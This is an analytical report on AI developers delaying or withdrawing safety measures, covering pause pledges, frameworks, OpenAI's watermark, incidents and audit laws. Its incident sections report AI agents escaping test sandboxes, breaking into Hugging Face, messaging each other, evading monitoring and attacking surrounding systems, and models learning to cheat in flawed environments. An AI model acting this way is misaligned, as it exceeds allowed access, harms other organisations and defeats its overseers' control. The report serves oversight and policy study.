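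The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, for example, replaced its pledge to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing in light of what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place.

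A company gives up nothing by promising to pause while the threshold is far away. It earns goodwill and may never have to keep the promise. By 2026 developers' own tests were placing models at or near the thresholds, and keeping the promises would have meant giving up revenue and perhaps the lead. The companies withdrew the promises at about that time. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which a firm gains little by stopping alone.

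Reviewers called the new conditions a moving goalpost and argued that they invite a race to the bottom, because each company may lower its standards once another has. The companies could answer that if one of them paused alone, a less careful developer would take the lead, but that reply would be stronger if they had settled how the conditions work. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed an option to slow or pause development together, but their proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If no outsider can check whether a rival has kept its safeguards, a company that wants to relax its own can easily conclude that the rival has already done so.

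### Mistral's objections

The French developer Mistral, which came last, disputed the method. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral argued that the index suits closed models, which the developer runs itself, and penalises models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that use Mistral's models decide how to configure and deploy them, so in Mistral's view they can build the controls they need. Mistral also said it complies with the EU's AI Act.

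The argument has some merit. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once customers have the weights. The other developers with many downloadable models, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, also finished in the bottom half. But a company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy regardless of the kind of model it sells, and Mistral had neither. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral many times but that it never answered the survey.

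Tsoy's model gives another reason to doubt the division of labour Mistral describes, because safety work by the provider helps every customer at once. If each of a thousand customers has to build its own filter, some will not. Mistral has shown little sign of changing course. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September that the American safety debate was a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

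### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check than most because it required a public document by a set date.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the 16. The six missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The 2026 Safety Index confirms that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework 16 months after the deadline.

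| When the framework appeared | Companies among the 16 |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Soon after it | Naver (June 2024) |
| February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |

Three companies already had the frameworks they promised, so the commitment led to seven new ones at most. The companies had nine months to publish, and six of those seven frameworks appeared in the month they were due. This looks like ordinary deferral that ended because there was a fixed deadline, but some companies might have published anyway because their rivals had.

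xAI met the deadline with a draft framework, published in February 2025. It said it would revise the draft within three months but released the final version in August. Reviewers for the 2026 index found that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to decide and has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI's and Anthropic's frameworks count equally in a tally of published frameworks, but the reviewers graded Anthropic's B- and xAI's D.

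### Which measures come early and which come late

The framework dates are one of the few direct records of timing. For other measures, the White House scores show only what companies had in place by the end of 2024, so a measure that few had may be late, or may be one that most will never adopt. Even so, the scores show a clear order in how widely companies had adopted the measures.

| Measure | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
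|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| State what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Red-team the model internally | 7 |
| Publish the results of safety tests | 5 |
| Restrict access to weights to staff who need it | 3, or 4 with Palantir |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme against insider threats | 1, or 2 with Palantir |

Descriptions come first, then tests, then controls that restrict the company's own staff or involve outsiders. The Safety Index shows a similar pattern a year and a half later. Five of nine developers had a framework, but the reviewers found that the thresholds were rarely numerical and that there were almost no independent audits.

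Cost explains well why the most common measures are common and the least common are rare. Publishing a page on a model's abilities is cheap, while defending its weights against a foreign government is expensive. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House's National Security Council, told the Financial Times that developers would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict staff access. The Free Press Journal adds that such steps could slow the development of models. But some cheap measures are also rare, such as writing a number into a threshold, which costs no money. A whistleblowing policy takes a few lawyers a few weeks, yet only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine developers, had published one.

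Visibility could explain why some measures are at the top of the list. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which is also advertising, whereas customers cannot see how well a developer guards its weights. But the scorers counted only what was public, so visible measures would come out ahead even if companies adopted hidden ones just as often. Rewards for reporting flaws are a fairer test, because they have to be public to work. The scorers found no evidence of them at half of the 16 companies, so visibility alone is evidently not enough to get a measure adopted.

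If competition determined the order in which developers adopt and drop safety measures, the measures that slow them down would be adopted last and dropped first. The retreat from pause commitments is the best evidence for this, and weight security also fits. Competition explains less well why some companies adopt more measures than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete hardest for the lead and have the best scores, while xAI and Mistral, which are further behind, have some of the worst. The leaders may have more money for safety staff and more to lose from a scandal. The race models also don't explain missing whistleblowing policies, since such policies don't delay releases.

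Many of the late measures, including numerical thresholds, audits, whistleblowing channels and government access, make it easier for people outside management to establish that a company broke its word. This may be another reason companies put them off. If a threshold is vague, nobody can show that a company crossed it. New York employers had the same reason to avoid a bias audit. This explanation rests on a handful of measures and companies, and it overlaps with the others because audits also cost money and take time.

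*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, set up in October 2026 to deal with superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies hire auditors in the last weeks of the year, just as they published frameworks in the month of the Paris summit, cost was probably not what had held them back. The terms of the contracts will be more informative than the hiring dates, especially whether auditors may publish findings that the company dislikes.

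## Case histories from AI developers

Scorecards record which safety measures a developer had in place on a certain date, but not the arguments that led to those decisions. Leaks, critics' complaints and the companies' own incident reports have made part of those arguments public for a few decisions. In five of the cases below, a developer held a measure back, published it late, withdrew it or applied it too narrowly, while in the last, OpenAI held back a model.

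### OpenAI's text watermark

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among several likely candidates. A text watermark slightly biases those choices, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 lecture that the company had a working prototype of such a watermark.

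In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not released its watermarking tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT. According to the Journal's story, as quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), staff had debated the project for roughly two years and the tool had been ready for about a year. One insider said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* adds that internal documents rated the watermark 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

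In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one, according to Willison (2024). But Digital Trends reports that 69% of ChatGPT users expected the tool to be unreliable and to cause false accusations of cheating, and that 30% said they would switch to a different chatbot if OpenAI introduced it. According to the Journal, employees wavered between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

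The watermark would have helped teachers, editors and readers but lost OpenAI customers, so the case fits the spillover model well. It also fits the competition model, because users who leave to avoid a watermark need a rival that doesn't use one. The 30% figure probably overstates how many users would have left, since people can say in a survey that they would leave without having to do it.

OpenAI gave different reasons in a statement of 4 August 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. It said it was still considering watermarking while it researched alternatives. People could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, it said, and detection might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the company was concentrating on images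 and sound, which it considered riskier.

These are serious objections. If "99.9% effective" meant that the detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand human-written essays, a school system that checked a million of them would accuse 1,000 innocent students. But OpenAI could have measured the error rate in a trial with a few universities. Its statement gave neither a date nor a result that would settle the question, so the company had put off the watermark without rejecting it.

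Google made the opposite decision about a similar tool, SynthID, and began marking text in its Gemini app in 2024. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, compared nearly 20 million Gemini answers with and without the mark and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. That removes one possible objection, that marking makes the writing worse. It doesn't show whether students would abandon a chatbot whose text their teachers could check, which was closer to OpenAI's worry. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible.

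### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, without a report on its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had published such reports alongside their models.

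Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, in this case after the family became generally available. That report came out in late June.

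In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google answered that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google's reply addressed whether the model had been tested, but the critics had complained that the public was already using it while nobody outside the company could read the results.

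The critics also counted the model as released on the day in March when people could first use it, whereas Google counted from general availability. Google wrote its own rule and decided which stage each model had reached, much as a New York employer decides whether its hiring tool needs an audit. Neither the White House nor the governments that hosted the summits could delay the launch or fine the company afterwards.

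Google may have had a sensible reason to wait, since a preview version can change and a report on the final version is more accurate. But it could have published a short report with the main results in March and a full one in June. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as its reply implies, the short report would have cost little, so money does not explain the delay. Pressure to launch quickly may explain part of it, but OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same pressure and had published reports with their models. The simplest explanation is that the report was the only part of the launch that could be late without delaying anything else.

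### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required. Its central commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic could change the policy itself. Under version 2, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent the public interest.

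Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, the company argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. Some of the stronger measures, such as the fourth of RAND's five security levels, became recommendations for the whole industry. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

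GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had, so the models in use in February 2026 were as well protected as before. The new policy also provides for regular risk reports, some with external review, and a published roadmap of safety goals. But the company withdrew a promise about future conduct, which matters a good deal to anyone who was relying on Anthropic to stop at some later point.

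It is less clear whether the change broke a promise. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision and had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this impression. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on a copy of the post said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. When he asked about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, he said, staff pointed him to the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

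Both accounts can be true, because the written text allowed changes that the spoken assurances did not mention. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other developer should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The disagreement about safety is about what one company would achieve by pausing alone. Suppose Anthropic stopped for six months. If its nearest rival were one month behind, the world would reach the next level of capability about a month later, and a different company would get there first. If the rival were a year behind, the pause would delay that level by the full six months and Anthropic would still lead. A pause could also persuade other companies to follow or give governments a reason to act. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when the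 race is close, and it depends on a pause having little influence on other companies or governments.

Of these cases, this one fits the model of competition best, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason and its policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. That explanation calls for some caution, because it places the cause outside the company. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and the difference by 2026 was that keeping it might soon be expensive. Reviewers for the Safety Index found the same retreat at three other developers.

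### The summer of 2026 at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, AI agents in the tests escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks shows several points at which somebody could have stopped them.

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for others and some agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn what this meant |
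| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A service the agents used had failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service, withdrew the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert; agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity | Stopped the test, connected it to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |

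The most useful safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, already existed. It uses software to read a model's written reasoning and actions and alert staff to signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before July the company ran this monitoring on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The June version might have done worse, because investigators have since improved their monitoring methods with the benefit of hindsight.

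OpenAI had also dealt with a milder form of the same problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that got round restrictions during limited use by staff. The company paused access, built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, and restored access several weeks before publishing the account on 20 July. That same day, its security staff found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face.

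OpenAI had turned off some of the tests' protections on purpose. A filter that blocks hacking would have hidden how well the models could hack, which the company needed to know to choose safeguards for release. Monitoring, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, was missing for a different reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. Cost may have mattered too, since monitoring adds an estimated 20% or so to the computing it covers, though OpenAI was already paying for some monitoring elsewhere.

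The failure after the 27 June alert was different, because the information had reached people who could act on it. OpenAI has not explained why they let the test continue, and says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs. It plans clearer rules on who must hear about such behaviour and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that these responsibilities had been unclear. In June, the default under uncertainty was to let the test run. The company reversed that default in August with its 30-minute rule on pausing suspicious activity.

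OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It blocked the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible by 25 July. By 18 August, about a month after discovering the break-in, it had paused training by trial and reward for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had made monitoring compulsory for tests of this kind. The stronger isolation of test environments was still unfinished in mid-August.

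These accounts come from OpenAI, which worked with outside lawyers while Alabama's attorney general was investigating, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its public summary of the same day says "should have". The outside groups METR and Redwood Research independently examined the models' behaviour rather than the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

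### The same summer at Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had been running without their usual safeguards in another organisation's testing environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which it says prompted the search.

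Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. According to the company, it also needed to tell the model in the prompt what it must not touch, check that the environment was sealed, and have monitoring that could intervene at once. The first of these takes a sentence or two. None of them requires a scientific advance or would have delayed a release by much, so neither expense nor the race between developers explains their absence well.

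The company had been working on security more broadly. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and made each team meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. The same month it froze changes to its training environments for about four weeks and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic writes that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic and the outside organisations may each have assumed that the other was responsible for sealing the evaluation environments, although Anthropic does not say so.

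Time pressure did play a part in training. By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. The company suspects that flaws in these environments, which can teach a model to cheat, contributed to the July incidents.

By 31 August Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and asked its outside testers to adopt a list of precautions. In the meantime it had paused external security tests and kept its riskier training environments off for several weeks. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests that look for it, including a task a model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

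Anthropic looked for its own incidents because a competitor, OpenAI, had published one. If OpenAI had kept its break-in quiet, Anthropic might have gone on testing with a single layer of defence for longer. One company's trial of a filter can inform every other buyer in the same way.

### Two releases that OpenAI delayed

On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. It slowed the model's development, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on this unclear result, whereas six weeks earlier a test had kept running after an unclear alert.

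OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The company had used the delay to train it to refuse more harmful requests and to add monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It had also built a test from the hardest July tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first warning.

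Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company did so because Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it in internal safety tests.

Several things made it easier for OpenAI to hold back the improved model than it would have been a year before. The company had learned in July what a model that ignores its limits can do, so the people deciding had a concrete sense of what the test result meant. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and holding back an improved version costs less than having no new model at all. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public while state officials investigated the break-in, so another incident would have been especially damaging. Any of these could have been decisive,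 and so could a sincere judgement that the model was unsafe.

Delay was only one possible response to that summer's incidents. In mid-August Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it had paused some of its tests and training that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had different models and different incidents, so the contrast between their responses is poor evidence of which company was more careful.

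### What chosen cases cannot prove

All these cases are public because something went wrong or somebody complained. Newspapers seldom report a delay that harmed nobody or a safeguard that a team installed on time. Suppose a developer has ten careless delays and ten sensible ones in a year, and outsiders hear of half the careless ones but only one in twenty of the sensible ones. On average, they would hear of ten careless delays for every sensible one. Case histories therefore can't show how often developers put off safety measures without good reason, or whether they do so more than other companies.

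These case histories also cannot show what would have happened without the incidents. OpenAI might have extended its monitoring to tests that autumn even without the break-in, and its spokesmen could say that the plan was already under way. But the break-in came before the change, and both developers named their incidents as a reason for acting, so the incidents probably sped up the changes, though by how many months is unknown.

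Each history also fits several explanations. The reasons for holding back the watermark included the risk of losing customers, doubts about the technique and worry about false accusations, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each mattered to the leaders who decided. Internal records from the time, especially a forecast of what the measure would cost or a note of who objected, would be better evidence than reasons given to reporters afterwards.

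A single case can still disprove a general claim. The watermark shows that developers don't always release a safeguard once it works. Competition doesn't always override caution either, as the shelved model shows. The companies made changes so quickly in August 2026 that they can't excuse the months before by saying that measures such as wider monitoring were beyond them.

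## Laws, purchasing rules and other policies meant to reduce delay

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took only weeks to adopt some safeguards they had gone without for months, but they did so only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Lawmakers, government buyers and insurers are trying to get safeguards adopted as quickly without an incident. Most of their policies are too new to have had any effect, so the evidence for them comes largely from their wording, earlier attempts and other industries.

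| Policy | Cause of delay it acts on | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No date by which anyone must act; no outside check | Safety frameworks and yearly independent audits of large developers | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No date by which anyone must act | Registration, safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
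| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No date by which anyone must act | Controls on AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody can tell good auditors from bad ones | Registration and standards for auditors | Signed in September 2026; registry due in 2027 |
| White House accord | Each developer waits for the others | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
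| California Executive Order N-5-26 | Safeguards win a vendor no extra sales | Vendors explain their safeguards to the state | Signed in March 2026; depends on agencies' rules |
| Certification and insurance | Buyers cannot judge quality and fear blame | Tests and audits in return for a certificate or cover | On sale; voluntary |

### Deadlines and fines

A deadline helps most when an organisation has put off safety measures without ever deciding to. The Illinois General Assembly set several deadlines in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Act's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to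 check that they do. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Act as the first American law to require such audits.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same kind of company and starts a year earlier, on 1 January 2027, but does not require an audit. Large developers must register with the state through a portal that is already open, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

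Both laws avoid the main weakness of New York City's rule on hiring tools, which let each employer decide privately whether it applied. They use computing power and revenue, which can be measured, to determine which developers are covered, although developers still calculate their own computing power. Starting in 2027, Illinois will also publish a list of large developers that have filed a yearly disclosure statement. There are few such companies and most are well known, so outsiders would notice a missing name. Researchers could then count how many listed companies had published an audit, which they could not do for employers in New York City.

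Fines in both states are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An Illinois developer that skipped its audit every year from 2028 to 2032 would owe at most $13 million, or about 0.5% of its revenue over those years if it earned $500 million a year. Delaying a model by three weeks would cost about $35 million if the model brought in $50 million a month (an invented figure). A developer that considered only the fines would pay for the audit, which is probably cheaper than the penalty, but would not delay a launch. Bad publicity and the attorney general's attention may matter more than the fines.

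Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the public could use the model, on the ground that the release was a preview. The Illinois Act requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they make a frontier model available for others to use. Access mainly for research or testing doesn't count, but a preview open to the public probably would, so Google would probably have had to publish a summary by the time of the preview. The Act also requires an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, with monthly updates to whoever used it. Most developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had published no whistleblowing policy.

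The Act's other duties would have changed little. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might not have been a reportable incident. The definition covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage), and models that deceive their developer in ways that raise the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody died in the break-in, and it is debatable whether the agents' behaviour met the last part of the definition.

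Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks may also encourage them to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to run a named test every three months and another promises to "test regularly". If both test every five months, only the first has clearly broken the law. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but a developer can meet that requirement in general terms. The state could check for this problem by comparing the 2026 and 2028 frameworks and counting how many numbers and dates had disappeared.

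The best evidence on timing is still the Seoul promise, since most of the frameworks that followed it appeared in the month they were due. If large developers behave the same way in Illinois, most will publish compliant frameworks and hire auditors in late 2027, or later in 2028 if they read the yearly audit duty as allowing it. But Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the three states' rules. OpenAI supported the bill and already had a safety framework, so this shows only that a coming law can prompt a new document.

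The revenue threshold addresses the objection that such laws burden small firms. A $2 million audit (again an invented price) would take 0.4% of a $500 million company's yearly revenue and 20% of a $10 million company's. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but the smaller companies that build some of them would still have to provide only basic transparency and incident reports. The exemption also means that no auditor will examine a dangerous model built by a small company.

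### Europe's postponement

The European Union has postponed many of the duties that its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. These duties are the heaviest in the Act and include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

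The case for postponing rests on the option value of waiting. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would set out how to comply, so a company that guessed at their contents might have had to build its records and controls twice. It would have gained nothing by starting early, because the standards would arrive either way. Small companies had the most to gain from waiting because they cannot afford to do the work twice.

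One argument against the postponement is that it harms people such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty tool in 2027, although data protection and discrimination laws still apply. The postponement has a stated reason and an end date, but until then high-risk systems stay in use without the new duties, which favours organisations that already run them.

Postponing can also make the next deadline less believable. Suppose preparing on time costs a company €200,000. If the deadline then moves and the standards change, the company has to redo €60,000 of the work. If the company waits and the deadline holds, it pays €100,000 extra for a rushed job. With a chance p that the deadline will move, preparing is cheaper on average as long as

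€100,000 × (1 − p) > €60,000 × p,

which means p below 62.5%. A company that had thought postponement 20% likely would have prepared. After seeing one postponement it might put the chance of another at 70%, and it would then wait. The companies that prepared for August 2026 bore costs that their slower competitors avoided, which teaches the same lesson.

Evidence that the postponement slowed European buyers' preparations is lacking. A fall in compliance spending after July 2026 would not be proof, because some companies had finished the work and others had sensibly paused until the standards came out. A better test would compare companies whose duties were postponed with companies in the same countries whose duties under the Act kept their original dates. If only the first group stopped hiring compliance staff and buying monitoring tools, the postponement would be the likely reason. New York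 City's postponements of its hiring law do not settle the question either, because too many other causes kept employers from posting audits.

Fixed dates are at least better than an open-ended wait. If the standards are late again in 2027, the EU will have to decide whether to keep its date. Lawmakers could keep it and let a company comply by any method it can justify in writing, which would remove the risk of doing the work twice.

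### Who checks, and who chooses the checker

After a developer meets a deadline for producing safety documents, someone has to check whether its practice matches them. The Illinois Act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

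These rules cover only whether the developer follows its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework would control the risk. The developer also decides what to redact, within limits set by the Act, and the state's agencies receive the redacted version.

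The developer also picks its auditor, and can pick a different one the next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR is itself one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot of on-site assessors. Anthropic had pledged in September 2026 to host outside evaluators of this kind, and OpenAI promised to match it. Both pledges are voluntary, and the companies choose whom to invite.

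The strongest evidence on this problem comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required plants to hire private auditors. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. In a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

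The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not be the only cause of its results. Auditing AI developers is also harder, because two competent people may disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a framework, while a second team can check a smoke reading by measuring the chimney again. But in both cases, auditors are biased because they depend on the company for next year's work.

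California has gone further than other states in regulating AI auditors, but less far in requiring audits. AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. SB 813, signed the same day, adds a voluntary higher tier of state-vetted "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order nine days later brought the registry's opening forward to 2027.

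In Akerlof's terms, these laws try to prevent lenient auditors from driving out strict ones. They should help a buyer who wants an audit but fears choosing a bad auditor. They do much less for a company that would rather not know what an audit would find. The rules also raise the price of an audit, because a registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. This requirement will burden small audit firms most.

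Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. The concern is that early rules lock in weak or mismatched standards. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the state to let companies reuse audits done for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow existing international and federal standards, so audit procedures can change as those standards do. A company that sells in many states could still face several slightly different audits.

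Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 1119, a narrower California law signed in September, does require operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits. The law covers even companies far below the frontier threshold. Because it concerns one kind of product and one group of users, auditors can ask more specific questions than "is this model safe?".

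The federal government has so far relied on promises. At the end of September the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Mondaq says the federal vision they endorsed favours self-regulation. The accord's deadline gives it some force, since the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Because the companies all made the same promises at the same time, the accord could also help stop developers waiting for their rivals to act. That would require each company to be able to see that the others had kept their promises.

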